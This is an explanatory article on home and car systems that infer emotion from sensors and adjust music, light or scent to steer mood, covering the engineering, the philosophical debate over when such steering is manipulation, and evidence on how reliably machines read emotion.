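# Homes and cars that sense emotion and try to change it

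## How a home or car senses mood and acts on it

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that studies machines that can recognise, express or influence human feelings. One application is a car, speaker or home system that infers how a person feels from their face, voice, bodily signals or ordinary behaviour, then changes the light, music or another part of the surroundings to shift that feeling. This second step is mood steering, and the feeling the system works towards, whoever chose it, is the target mood.

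Engineers mostly present mood steering as help, such as calming a driver or reassuring someone alone at home. A company could use the same equipment to get people to listen longer or buy more. Much of the dispute is therefore about where attunement, a response that serves ends the person has or would endorse, becomes manipulation. People easily confuse four claims that each need their own evidence: that the machine reads an emotion correctly, that its action changes the emotion, that the changed emotion alters what the person does, and that the system wrongs or harms someone. For example, a slow song may well calm a driver even if the software wrongly classed the driver as angry.

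For example, a commuter might be driving home behind a delivery van that stops every hundred metres. A small camera in the steering wheel films her face, and software computes her heart rate from the video. Electrodes in the rim detect a rise in her skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweat, and pressure sensors detect a tighter grip. Together, the readings cross the software's threshold for stress. The car turns the radio down and offers a slower playlist, which she accepts. A few minutes later, the readings have fallen and the system makes no further changes to the music.

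*AutoEmotive* (Hernandez, Benavides and colleagues, 2014) describes nearly every part of this scene. The team at the MIT Media Lab had built the camera and the electrodes into a steering wheel. They had proposed the change of music but not yet tested it.

### From signals to an estimate

Current designs rely mainly on cameras, which record facial expression, head position and gaze. *MILD*, a 2026 paper on cabin assistants, describes systems that also estimate heart and breathing rates from ordinary colour video of the face. Microphones pick up words and tone of voice. The car logs speed, braking and steering movements, and an entertainment system logs what people browse, play and skip. Karas, Schuller and Schuller (2024), in *Audiovisual affect recognition for autonomous vehicles*, point out that manufacturers already install cameras and microphones for speech and gesture commands, so emotion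 recognition might need no extra hardware. The training data in *InCarEmo* (2026) combine colour and infrared video, cabin sound and the text of conversations, all from scripted scenes in a car.

Software then turns the signals into an estimate of affect, which covers both brief emotions and longer moods. Some systems choose from a short list of named emotions such as anger, fear, sadness and joy. Others place every feeling on two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how activated or calm the person is). If both scales run from −1 to 1, the commuter behind the van might be at (−0.5, 0.7), and a bored driver on an empty motorway at (−0.3, −0.6). Skin conductance follows arousal but indicates little about valence, so a driver singing along to a favourite song and a driver cursing a van can produce much the same trace. Facial expression and choice of words are better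 indicators of valence.

Nobody can observe a feeling directly, so a home or car has to infer it from outward signs. In *Affective Computing*, the 1995 technical report that laid out the field, Picard suggested using a hidden Markov model. Such a model represents a person as being in one of a few states at any moment, such as interest, joy or distress. It assigns a probability to each move between states and, within each state, to each observable sign, such as a certain inflection of the voice. An algorithm then finds the sequence of states that best explains the signs observed over time. Picard wanted to train the model on one person at a time because the same emotion can produce different bodily responses in different people.

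Neural networks have largely taken over the job of inferring emotion, and language models have begun to do it too. The conversational agent in *Empathic Grounding* (2024) gives a language model the question it asked, the user's spoken answer and the user's facial expression. The model returns one emotion label and values for valence, arousal and dominance (roughly, how much in control the person feels).

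The raw signals are hard to interpret because coffee, exercise and mental effort change the body in ways that resemble emotion. Comparing people with their own baseline partly addresses this. In *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025), each simulator session begins with free driving, which serves as that driver's baseline before the crashes and delays start. Even so, Braun, Weber and Alt (2021), in *Affective Automotive User Interfaces*, judged emotion detection too inaccurate for confident interventions on the road.

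### The target mood and the choice of action

A system that estimates someone's mood needs a target mood before it can decide whether to act. For drivers, researchers mostly agree that the target should be medium arousal and slightly positive valence. Braun and colleagues trace this target to the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which holds that people perform best at medium arousal and worse when they are very calm or very excited, and to later simulator studies that added valence. The target is meant to keep driving safe rather than to maximize happiness. Intense happiness usually brings high arousal, so a system built on this model would try to calm an elated driver as well as an angry one.

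A living room has no comparable standard for which mood to aim for. Picard imagined a host who tells the computer to arrange a peaceful ambience for a party. There the user chooses the mood, but a designer, a landlord or an advertiser could choose it instead.

Yamauchi, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-Aware Smart Home Automation Based on the eBICA Model*, give the next step, the choice of action, an exact form. The group, most of it at the University of Osaka, took the formula from eBICA, a blueprint for the mental processes of artificial agents that researchers had used mainly for virtual characters:

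B(a) = −‖F − A(a)‖

F is the target mood, a is a candidate action, and A(a) is the feeling the system predicts will follow that action. The double bars stand for the distance between F and A(a). The minus sign gives the shortest distance the highest score, B(a), and the system carries out the action with the highest score.

In this invented example, a car represents each feeling as a pair (valence, arousal) and chooses the action it predicts will bring the driver closest, in straight-line distance, to a target. The target is (0.2, 0.1), mildly pleasant and fairly calm. The car predicts that slow music will bring the driver to (0.0, 0.3) and that an energetic playlist will bring her to (0.5, 0.7). Slow music lands √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 from the target and the playlist √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67, so the car chooses slow music. If a seller who prefers cheerful, excited customers sets the target at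 (0.6, 0.6) instead, the playlist lands 0.14 away and slow music 0.67, so the car chooses the playlist. The sensors, predictions and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so the driver could not tell from the equipment which target the car was using.

The formula doesn't include the driver's current feeling, so the predictions should account for it, since slow music affects a furious driver differently from a sleepy one. Doing nothing is also an option only if the designers include it in the list of actions. Suppose they do, and that without intervention the driver would drift to (−0.1, 0.2), which is 0.32 from the original target. Slow music would still get the driver closer to the target, but only by about 0.03, and probably no one can predict a song's effect that precisely.

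eBICA also includes an equation for the way the emotion, E, changes from one moment to the next:

E(t+1) = (1 − r)E(t) + r(c₁A(t) + c₂S(t) + c₃F(t))

A is the appraisal of the situation, S stands for bodily signs such as heart rate and facial expression, r sets the speed of change, and the three c's are weights. The last term makes sense for an artificial character, whose goals may affect its simulated emotions, but it is odd in an estimate of a person's emotions because it pulls the estimate towards the target whether or not the person has changed. For valence alone, if r is 0.5, each weight is one third and the target is 0.6, the equation gives 0.1 at the next step even when the current estimate and every outward sign are 0. A system that used the equation literally would log an improvement that the person had not felt.

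Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether a change in a home's behaviour can lower anxiety. They simplified the experiment by using a questionnaire to measure emotion and having an experimenter manually steer a robot vacuum, whose careful driving was meant to reassure people. The automatic sensing and selection existed only as a design.

### What a car or home can change

*Exploring Empathy for Emotion-Aware Vehicles* (Berens, Kitting and colleagues, 2026) bases five car responses on a model of emotion regulation that the psychologist James Gross published in 1998. Gross orders five methods by when they act as an emotion develops: choosing a situation, modifying it, shifting attention, reinterpreting what is happening, and changing the emotional response. For example, a commuter stuck behind a courier's van can change her situation by turning into a side street. She can also shift her attention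 to the radio, or reinterpret the delay by considering that the courier has forty parcels left and nowhere to park. Once she is angry, she can still work on her bodily response by breathing slowly.

A machine can act at the same points, and the table lists the usual means. The scents in the table come from a Hyundai concept cabin that The Truth About Cars' *It's Blissss* (2017) reported on.

| Means | Example | Where it mainly acts | Source |
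|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The least stressful way home, even if it is slower | Situation | Hernandez and colleagues |
| Light | Orange for a sad driver, green for a hurried one, blue for one facing an aggressive motorist | Situation, perhaps bodily response | Berens and colleagues |
| Music | 150 beats a minute against sadness, 75–80 against time pressure or provocation | Attention and bodily response | Berens and colleagues |
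| Content | Films, games or playlists that suit the passenger's inferred state | Attention | Karas and colleagues |
| Voice | An assistant that puts a frustrating event in a better light | Interpretation | Berens and colleagues |
| Temperature | A stream of cool air for a tired driver | Bodily response | Braun and colleagues |
| Scent | Lavender or eucalyptus to calm, peppermint or cedar to wake | Bodily response | The Truth About Cars |

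The third column is approximate, since one song can distract a driver and slow her breathing at the same time. A voice can also affect mood through its tone, without reinterpreting the situation. MIT Media Lab's *Empathic GPS* measures the driver's arousal from her body and adjusts the navigation voice to match it in one mode. In another mode, the voice does the opposite, so an agitated driver hears a calm voice.

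Gross's model describes people who regulate their own emotions, and so does the definition that Braun and colleagues adopt, in which emotion regulation consists of strategies "we use to increase, maintain, or decrease" an emotional response. In a car, software applies these strategies to someone else, who may not know about it. Some methods are easier to notice than others. A driver hears the assistant's remark about the courier and can disagree with it, but she may never notice that the dashboard has turned slightly bluer. Braun and colleagues mention several proposals to influence drivers through subliminal light cues of this kind.

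### Measuring again

A closed-loop system senses a feeling, acts on it, senses the result and adjusts. *A New Affect-Perceiving Interface and Its Application to Personalized Music Selection* (Healey, Picard and Dabek, 1998) describes one of the earliest, a music selector for a wearable computer called *The Affective DJ*. Its only sensor measured skin conductance on the palm twenty times a second. At the end of each song, the program averaged the last thirty seconds of readings and stored the change from the previous song's average as the new song's effect on that listener. After a session of random songs, it began choosing songs for two playlists, one meant to raise the listener's baseline skin conductance by one microsiemens and the other to lower it by the same amount.

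Four people tried it, but a wrongly connected sensor spoiled one person's data. The relaxing playlist lowered conductance in every usable case, while the energising one did not always raise it. The program had so few songs that it kept repeating the one that fitted best, which annoyed two listeners. Listeners could also do homework or use a computer during the session, so a fall in conductance could have come from finishing an exercise rather than from the music. Any closed loop has this problem outside the laboratory, since the commuter's pulse may drop because the van has turned off rather than because of the playlist.

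Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink (2011), in *Tune in to your emotions*, gave their music player a target for a bodily signal instead of having it estimate emotion, because they thought the step from bodily signals to feelings too unreliable. In a laboratory test, 24 people listened for eight minutes to either songs they had named as their happiest or a sad cello piece. Skin temperature was higher with the sad music (0.92 against 0.21 on a standardised scale). A player meant to cheer someone up can therefore look for songs that cool that person's skin. Janssen and colleagues aimed at moods, which change slowly and have no particular object, so they averaged over minutes and ignored the brief emotions within a song.

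Karas and colleagues want the system to learn from its mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior based on a numerical reward. In their example, a self-driving car detects fear in a passenger and drives more gently. If the passenger's mood doesn't improve, the car treats its reading of fear as doubtful and revises it for similar situations in future. The researchers suggest long-term wellbeing as the reward. The choice of reward sets the mood the car aims for, so a different reward would train the car to behave differently.

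### Who starts the change

Many homes and cars change people's moods without sensing emotion. A "relax" scene that dims the lamps is a fixed setting, and the person who taps it has already noticed how she feels, decided how she wants to feel and chosen how to get there. Someone else in the household can also make these decisions. In the five families studied in *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026), caregivers watched the child themselves and decided how to adjust light, sound, airflow and temperature to suit the child's state. One family kept different lighting scenes for different activities and moods.

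Braun and colleagues describe a carmaker's wellness programme that uses a ten-minute sequence of light, climate and music to liven up the driver on a long journey. The driver switches it on knowing its purpose, and the software controls the details. The programme may also adapt to data from a fitness tracker, which makes it partly closed-loop even though the driver started it.

When a system steers mood automatically, it also chooses when to act. Hernandez and colleagues proposed this approach but warned that a car that selects songs for a stressed driver takes away some of her control, and that lack of control is itself a cause of stress. They suggested a compromise between recommending music and selecting it, and argued that anything meant to reduce stress should give people more control. The commuter's car offered the playlist and waited for an answer, which is one version of that compromise.

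### From affective computing to language models

Picard's 1995 report already contains most of the idea. It describes rooms that sense feelings and adjust lighting, sound and temperature "to match or help create an appropriate mood", and a "digital disc jockey" in the car that picks music for the driver's mood at the end of the day. The report defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". In her book *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) changed "influences" to "deliberately influences". She wrote in 1995 that the worst outcome of machines that recognise and induce emotion might be manipulation for malicious purposes, but that films, marketing and politics already manipulated emotions. As a safeguard, she proposed that a computer that reads emotions should show people what it is reading.

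Healey (2000), in *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, brought the bodily sensors into cars. For years afterwards, the main purpose of sensing or changing a driver's mood was to make driving safer. Çano, Coppola and colleagues (2020), in *Mood-based On-Car Music Recommendations*, still described their recommender as a way to regulate the driver's mood and thereby her driving. If a car drives itself, there is less reason to aim for medium arousal, so Karas and colleagues turn from the driver's safety to the passengers' comfort and entertainment.

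Generative models have given these systems more actions to choose from. The Affective DJ had to pick from a small pool of recordings. *Wearable Music2Emotion* (2025) uses written prompts to generate clips meant to evoke particular emotions, and records the listener's brain activity through a headband. Its first round covered 20 people and about 14 hours. *MindMelody* (2026) combines music generation and brain sensing in a closed loop, using brain signals to personalise the music.

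Language models have changed the selection step. The cabin assistant in *A holistic perception system of internal and external monitoring* (2025) runs Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle. Separate modules classify the driver's facial emotion, the driver's activity and sounds such as horns, and a majority vote over successive readings filters out momentary errors. When one of these changes markedly, the software writes a short prompt about the change and the model composes a spoken reply. Such assistants may soon operate the car's equipment as well as talk. *Automotive-ENV* (2025) tests AI agents on 420 tasks in an Android car system that controls climate, seats and media, and these controls cover several rows of the table above.

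Older systems used written rules that linked each emotion to a response. *Empathic Grounding* deliberately omits such rules and has a language model choose the agent's expression, gestures and words. This probably makes conversation more natural, but it also makes the target mood harder to find. In the Osaka formula, the target is written explicitly as F. In a newer assistant, it may exist only as a phrase in the manufacturer's instructions to the model or as a tendency learned in training. Changing an instruction from "keep the driver calm" to "keep the passengers entertained" takes only a few words.

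## Arguments about when influencing a mood is manipulation

A car can use the same sensors and songs to move a driver towards a mood she chose or one a seller chose for her. Whether the seller's use is manipulation depends partly on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute, and European law applies its own test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, writers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion. A slow song doesn't force a driver to do anything or give her a reason to do it, so it falls in the disputed area between coercion and rational persuasion.

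Three cases help to compare the definitions. In the merge case, the commuter is about to join fast motorway traffic. The car detects stress and, without telling her, switches to a slow piece of music so that she will merge more calmly. In the offer case, the road ahead is easy. The car detects the same stress and plays the same piece, and three minutes later the screen offers her an extended warranty, because the manufacturer has found that calmer drivers buy more. (The example assumes that mood changes purchases, which would have to be tested in experiments.) In the request case, she asks for something calming and the car plays the same piece. Most people would probably accept what the car does in the request case, object to it in the offer case and be unsure about it in the merge case.

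### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting them. For example, a driver may hear the music her car plays without knowing that the car chose it because she was tense, or that the purpose was to sell her something. The paper argues that digital devices make such ignorance likely because people stop noticing equipment they use every day.

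The offer fits this definition well. Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist who advertised to people suspected of depression at the hours when they were thought to feel worst. The car goes further, because it creates the favourable moment instead of waiting for one. The request doesn't fit, because the driver knows what the music is for.

The merge is harder to classify. It is covert, but Susser and colleagues judge nudges (changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options) partly by whether they exploit a weakness or try to correct it. Calming a tense driver looks like a correction. But they also think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because this works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. In their view, even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it leaves people unable to understand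 their own behaviour. The commuter, for example, might believe she had got over her fear of merging when the car had been managing it for her. A large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh that harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, objects that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, is nearly thirty and sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The car could display the words "calming music before offers" and go on selling warranties to drivers who had read them. If manipulation had to be hidden, the company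 would no longer be manipulating anyone. Whether it manipulated a particular driver would also depend on how observant she was, which seems the wrong basis for judging the company. Klenk also fears that if manipulation is thought to require hiding, governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the companies.

### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from the standards they should meet, whether or not the attempt is secret. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

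One of Noggle's examples closely resembles the offer. Jill is worried that her employer will lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of her job so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully. The layoffs are irrelevant to that decision, just as a driver's calm is irrelevant to whether a warranty is worth its price. A manufacturer that uses the calm to make the price less noticeable is therefore doing much the same as Jack.

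Playing slow music during the merge is not manipulation if the designer believes that panic distracts drivers from the traffic and wants to restore their attention, because the designer is trying to move them towards the standard. Noggle calls this sort of influence "non-rational counselling" and includes behaviour therapy in it.

Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. He chose this rule by analogy with lying, since a person who says something false but believes it isn't a liar. A drawback is that a sincere advertiser never manipulates. A sales manager who is convinced that every driver needs the warranty, and that stressed drivers are too rattled to see it, could calm drivers to get them to buy it without manipulating them. The manager might be partly right, since some people presumably read a contract better when they are calm.

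When software chooses how to influence a mood, there may be no intention to judge. A program could try thousands of songs and keep those followed by the most sales without anyone at the company having a view about what drivers ought to feel. Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. This definition concerns what happens in the person, so the sales program might satisfy it if drivers mistook their relief at the music for enthusiasm about the warranty being sold.

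The 1996 definition makes no exception for consent, so even a mood change that the driver requests can count as manipulation. Suppose the driver is coming home from a funeral and asks for cheerful music, but the car's designer thinks grief is the fitting emotion. Under a literal reading of the definition, the designer is a manipulator for building a car that does what the driver asks.

### Bypassing reflection

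Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". Manipulation is therefore a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising clearly manipulative and a road sign warning of deer clearly not. If a car uses music to influence a driver's mood when offering her a warranty, the offer is close to the subliminal end. She has time to think about the warranty, which costs money, but the music gives her nothing to think about.

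A driver with two seconds to pick a gap in traffic can't deliberate much anyway, so it is hard to know how much reflection would be sufficient. Sunstein admits that his definition of manipulation may not cover attempts to change judgments that people properly make automatically. A driver who asks for a calming song is an easier case. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of to help him stop drinking, and he regards manipulation as justified when the person has consented to it in this way. The driver's request is a very mild version of the same thing.

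In a footnote, Sunstein exempts attempts to put people in a good mood, for instance by taking them to lunch, as long as nobody is trying to influence their choices. This seems right about lunch but less so about a carmaker that pays its managers according to drivers' recorded happiness and therefore cheers drivers up in the last five minutes of each trip. Nobody is trying to influence a choice, but a driver who found out could reasonably feel used, and Sunstein treats a justified sense of betrayal as a common mark of manipulation. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with one of the article's own examples of manipulative conduct, an experiment in which Facebook showed 689,003 people more positive or more negative material to see how it affected their moods.

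Sunstein treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question, and his answer depends partly on who is doing it. Even strong manipulation can improve people's welfare if the influencer is benign and informed, though it still offends their autonomy and dignity. He considers even mild manipulation unacceptable when the influencer is malign or uninformed. A well-meaning carmaker whose software mistakes concentration for stress is uninformed in this sense, so even mild manipulation by its cars would be unacceptable.

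### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method of bringing it about without caring whether it shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this careless influence, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

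The 2024 version also covers systems that have no intentions. A video recommendation program's function is to keep people watching, and that explains its choices without reference to giving viewers reasons. The program that learned which songs sell warranties is manipulative in the same way, whatever its designers believed.

However, the definition covers far more than the offer. Slow music gives a driver no reason to be calm. The car plays it because it works, whether the purpose is to ease a merge, prepare a sale or fulfil a request, so all three cases are manipulation if one applies the definition literally. One could reply that a driver who requests the music is managing her own mood and only using the car to do it, but the definition would need an extra clause to exclude that case. Klenk accepts that it remains a challenge to keep the category from being too broad. Klenk also doesn't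 treat manipulation as wrong in itself, and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children, so one needs a second theory to identify the objectionable cases.

The table shows how the four definitions apply when the car changes the music unannounced in the first two cases.

| Definition | Merge | Offer | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Doubtful: hidden, but perhaps corrects a weakness | Yes, unless the driver sees through it | No |
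| Noggle (1996) | No | Yes, unless the seller is sincere | No, with odd exceptions |
| Sunstein | Unclear, since there is little time to reflect | Yes, to a high degree | Justified by consent |
| Klenk | Yes, though perhaps permissible | Yes | Yes, if read literally |

A small design change would settle most of the disagreement about the merge. The car could say that the traffic ahead is fast and ask whether the driver would like calmer music. She would then know the reason for the music and could decline it, so there would be little basis for calling it manipulative under any of the four definitions.

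### Moods and surroundings

All four definitions are about someone influencing someone else, but people also influence themselves through their surroundings. Krueger and Osler (2019), in *Engineering Affect*, describe "affective niches", the surroundings that people arrange to shape how they feel. For example, people put on music before dinner or choose the lamps and pictures for an office, and these then affect their mood without needing their attention. A woman who chose her reading lamp ten years ago may never think about what it does for her evenings. So an influence is not suspicious merely because the person doesn't notice it.

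Krueger and Osler argue that the places people use to regulate their feelings work well because people trust them and have often adapted them to their own needs. A closed-loop system does the adapting for them. This could work very well as long as the system serves the person's own goals. But if the manufacturer changes the target mood in an overnight update, the person will go on trusting a room that someone else has altered. Krueger and Osler see a similar vulnerability in the internet, where people can come to depend on companies and algorithms they neither understand nor control to regulate their feelings.

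In *Mind Invasion* (2016), Slaby thinks philosophers have focused too much on individuals who choose tools to improve their own feelings. The main example is an intern at a large company who gradually learns when to show enthusiasm, how to joke with superiors and which fears to hide. After a few years, this feels natural. Slaby calls such shaping "mind invasion" if it noticeably goes against the person's earlier orientation and harms their long-term flourishing. It can happen without anyone planning it, and no single day at the office would look like manipulation.

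Defining attunement by what a person would endorse is difficult because the system may shape what she endorses. If a car has soothed its driver every evening for five years, her approval may itself be a product of those years. Asking her before she starts using the system, or after a few months without it, would be more informative. Slaby's first condition is not enough on its own either, because a reckless driver who becomes patient has also moved away from an earlier orientation. The judgment then depends on the second condition, and people disagree about what counts as flourishing.

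### The case for steering moods

The simplest defence is that people already routinely regulate their own emotions to work better, behave appropriately or just feel better. *Digital Emotion Regulation* describes how they now use smartphones and other digital technology to do this. A car that helps them is a convenience. This argument supports influencing a person's mood when they ask for it, including through a standing instruction such as "calm me down before difficult merges". It is much weaker when someone else has chosen the target mood.

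Another defence is that designers can't avoid influencing mood, because every room affects it, as does a silent car with a grey interior. Sunstein similarly argues that default options, which apply when a person does nothing, are unavoidable and so not manipulative in themselves. Sunstein also limits manipulation to intentional influence, because it would be odd to say that cold weather manipulates people. But a grey interior doesn't change according to who is sitting in it or what they are about to buy. Susser and colleagues contrast old advertisements, which were the same for everyone who drove past, with systems that adjust to each user in real time. Even if some influence is unavoidable, that doesn't justify choosing a particular influence for a particular person at the moment when it is most profitable.

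The best argument for the merge is that calming a driver protects other people. Sunstein's welfare objection to manipulation assumes that people know their own interests best, but other road users have interests too, and an angry driver may be content to stay angry. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. On that view, someone could call the merge manipulative and still defend it. This defence depends on evidence that the music makes people drive more safely, since a calmer driver is not necessarily a safer one. It also does not apply when the car is parked, and it does little to justify a system in a living room.

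### Whether disclosure would spoil the effect

To justify secrecy, a carmaker would have to argue both that the music protects other road users and that it stops working once the driver knows its purpose. She might resent it, or listen so closely for the effect that she never relaxes.

Experiments on nudges give some reason to doubt that telling people about an influence removes its effect. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default option. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose and others afterwards, and then let them revise their choices. The default still influenced people despite the disclosure.

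In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues let laboratory participants contribute real money to reducing carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions. The researchers told one group that the default might influence them, another its purpose, and a third both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect.

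These results don't transfer directly to music. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they read it as advice, and knowing about the default removes neither reason. A song, however, has to affect the listener's feelings. A finding of no significant change also doesn't rule out a change too small for the experiment to detect. Still, the two studies are evidence against the general claim that an influence has to be secret to work.

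Telling the driver about the music before an offer could have two effects. It might stop the music from calming her, or it might leave her calm but more careful about letting her mood decide the purchase. If only the second happens, a carmaker can announce the music before a merge and it will still calm her, but a seller who announces it before an offer will lose sales. The seller would then have a motive for secrecy that the safety engineer doesn't share.

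Disclosure isn't always enough. Susser and colleagues think people need to know who is influencing them, how and why, so a small musical note on the dashboard would tell a driver very little. Sunstein thinks openness is necessary in ordinary cases but not sufficient. If a cinema chain announced that its previews were full of subliminal advertisements, the audience could still fairly object.

### Consent in shared spaces

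A driver can agree to calming music for herself, but everyone else in the car hears it too. Sunstein, discussing legislation, argues that a majority's wish to manipulate people does not justify manipulating someone who objects. The same reasoning applies when three people in a car like the mood system and the fourth doesn't.

Expectations also matter. Sunstein judges manipulation partly by people's roles, since everyone knows that an advertiser wants to sell something. Guests likewise expect a host to choose the music and dim the lights, and few would call a candlelit dinner manipulation. But they don't expect the lighting system to analyze their faces, so a guest might consent to the lighting and refuse the sensing. A home could be set to exclude data from anyone who hasn't agreed to sensing, although the resulting light would still reach them.

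Some people can't easily object or leave. Krueger and Osler say that arranging one's own surroundings may be something of a privilege, because people with their own bedrooms and offices have more control over how those places make them feel. A lodger, a cleaner or a passenger in a moving taxi has much less control, so their silence about the music is poor evidence of consent.

The people present may also need different things. A tired driver may need livelier music while a baby is asleep in the back. Safety is a good reason to put the driver first while the car is moving, although cool air aimed at her might make her more alert without waking the baby. In a living room, there is usually no such reason to put one person's mood before another's, so the household has to negotiate, as people already do when choosing what to listen to.

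In Sunstein's view, children have a weaker objection to being manipulated than adults do, and parents manipulate young children all the time, partly for the children's own good, though autonomy and dignity still set some limits. The parents' concern for the child justifies this, so the justification doesn't extend to a company that wants the child to keep watching. Slaby's test is also hard to apply to young children, because a three-year-old has hardly any earlier orientation for a system to go against.

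### Questions to ask of a system

No single definition gives a satisfactory answer in all three cases, but the arguments suggest five questions to ask about any home or car that influences mood.

- Who set the target mood? If the person did, the system is probably helping with something she already does for herself. If a designer or advertiser did, one needs to know what they wanted from it.
- Who benefits? Often several people do, since a calm driver is good for her, for other road users and for the carmaker's reputation. It helps to ask whether the company would still play the music if it earned nothing by doing so.
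- Does the person know? She should know who is trying to change her mood and for what purpose, as well as that the music has changed.
- Can she refuse? Refusing should be easy and shouldn't cost her something unrelated, such as navigation. The same applies to passengers, guests and anyone else the system affects.
- Does the action address the cause of the feeling, or only the feeling? Slow music may be all that a driver needs behind a delivery van. If she is tense because a brake warning has just come on, she needs a garage, and calming her could make her ignore it.

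## Tests of whether machines can read emotion

A car may turn the radio down because its software has classed the driver as stressed. Researchers can't check such software against the feeling itself, so they compare its output with a label that a person supplied. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, a long review of research on faces and emotion, Barrett and colleagues (2019) therefore advise readers to replace the word "accuracy" with "agreement".

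### Training and scoring a recogniser

Engineers train a recogniser by giving a program many labelled examples and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how a team at Google did this for faces. Annotators watched short clips of public video, each with one face highlighted, and marked which of 28 kinds of expression they saw. They received no definitions or examples, because the team wanted an ordinary person's impression. Software then tracked the face through the clip and reduced each frame to a list of features. A neural network that retains information from earlier frames learned to predict the annotators' labels from how these features changed.

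Such a program predicts which emotion a rater would see in a face, which may not be what the person felt. The rater's answer also depends on the choices offered. Barrett and colleagues point out that a rater choosing from six emotion words can't describe a scowl as puzzled or determined, although people do match scowls to those states when researchers offer them. A short list therefore makes raters agree more than they otherwise would.

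Other researchers take their labels from actors, who know which emotion they are supposed to portray but may not feel it. Actors also vary in how they portray the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and distinctive facial configurations.

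Asking people how they feel is probably the most direct way to measure the feeling itself. But they have to notice the feeling and name it, which is often impossible for people with alexithymia, a difficulty in describing emotions. Drivers also can't fill in a questionnaire while driving.

A recogniser's score also depends heavily on the test material. Barrett and colleagues report that programs that detect facial movements, such as a lowered brow, agreed with expert human coders about 99% of the time when the training and test images came from the same collection, and about 90% when they came from different collections. All those faces were well lit and looked straight at the camera. In a 2017 contest that used less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%. The programs' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases detected,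 was below 0.65.

Programs have had years to improve since then, but even perfect detection of lowered brows would not show whether a driver was angry or squinting into low sun.

### How closely faces follow feelings

Many recognisers rely on the idea that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression. Barrett and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. They cite a meta-analysis that pooled results from 76 studies and 4,487 people. The intensity of the expected expression had an average correlation of 0.31 with measures of the emotion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes.

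Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, reported similar results. On average, an emotion occurred with its complete predicted expression in about one case in eight (0.13). The rate rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

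Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They argued that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They also argued that it would have been larger if the meta-analysis had not excluded some relevant studies, including those of amusement.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a large effect. A correlation of 0.30 between feeling and expression is good evidence that emotions influence faces, but it doesn't help a car much in judging one driver. If the strength of a feeling and the strength of its expression both follow bell curves, software that used the expression to guess whether someone's feeling was stronger or weaker than average would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

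People also use their faces to communicate. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is reputed to show real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. A commuter alone in her car has no audience, so her face may reveal even less than faces in a laboratory do.

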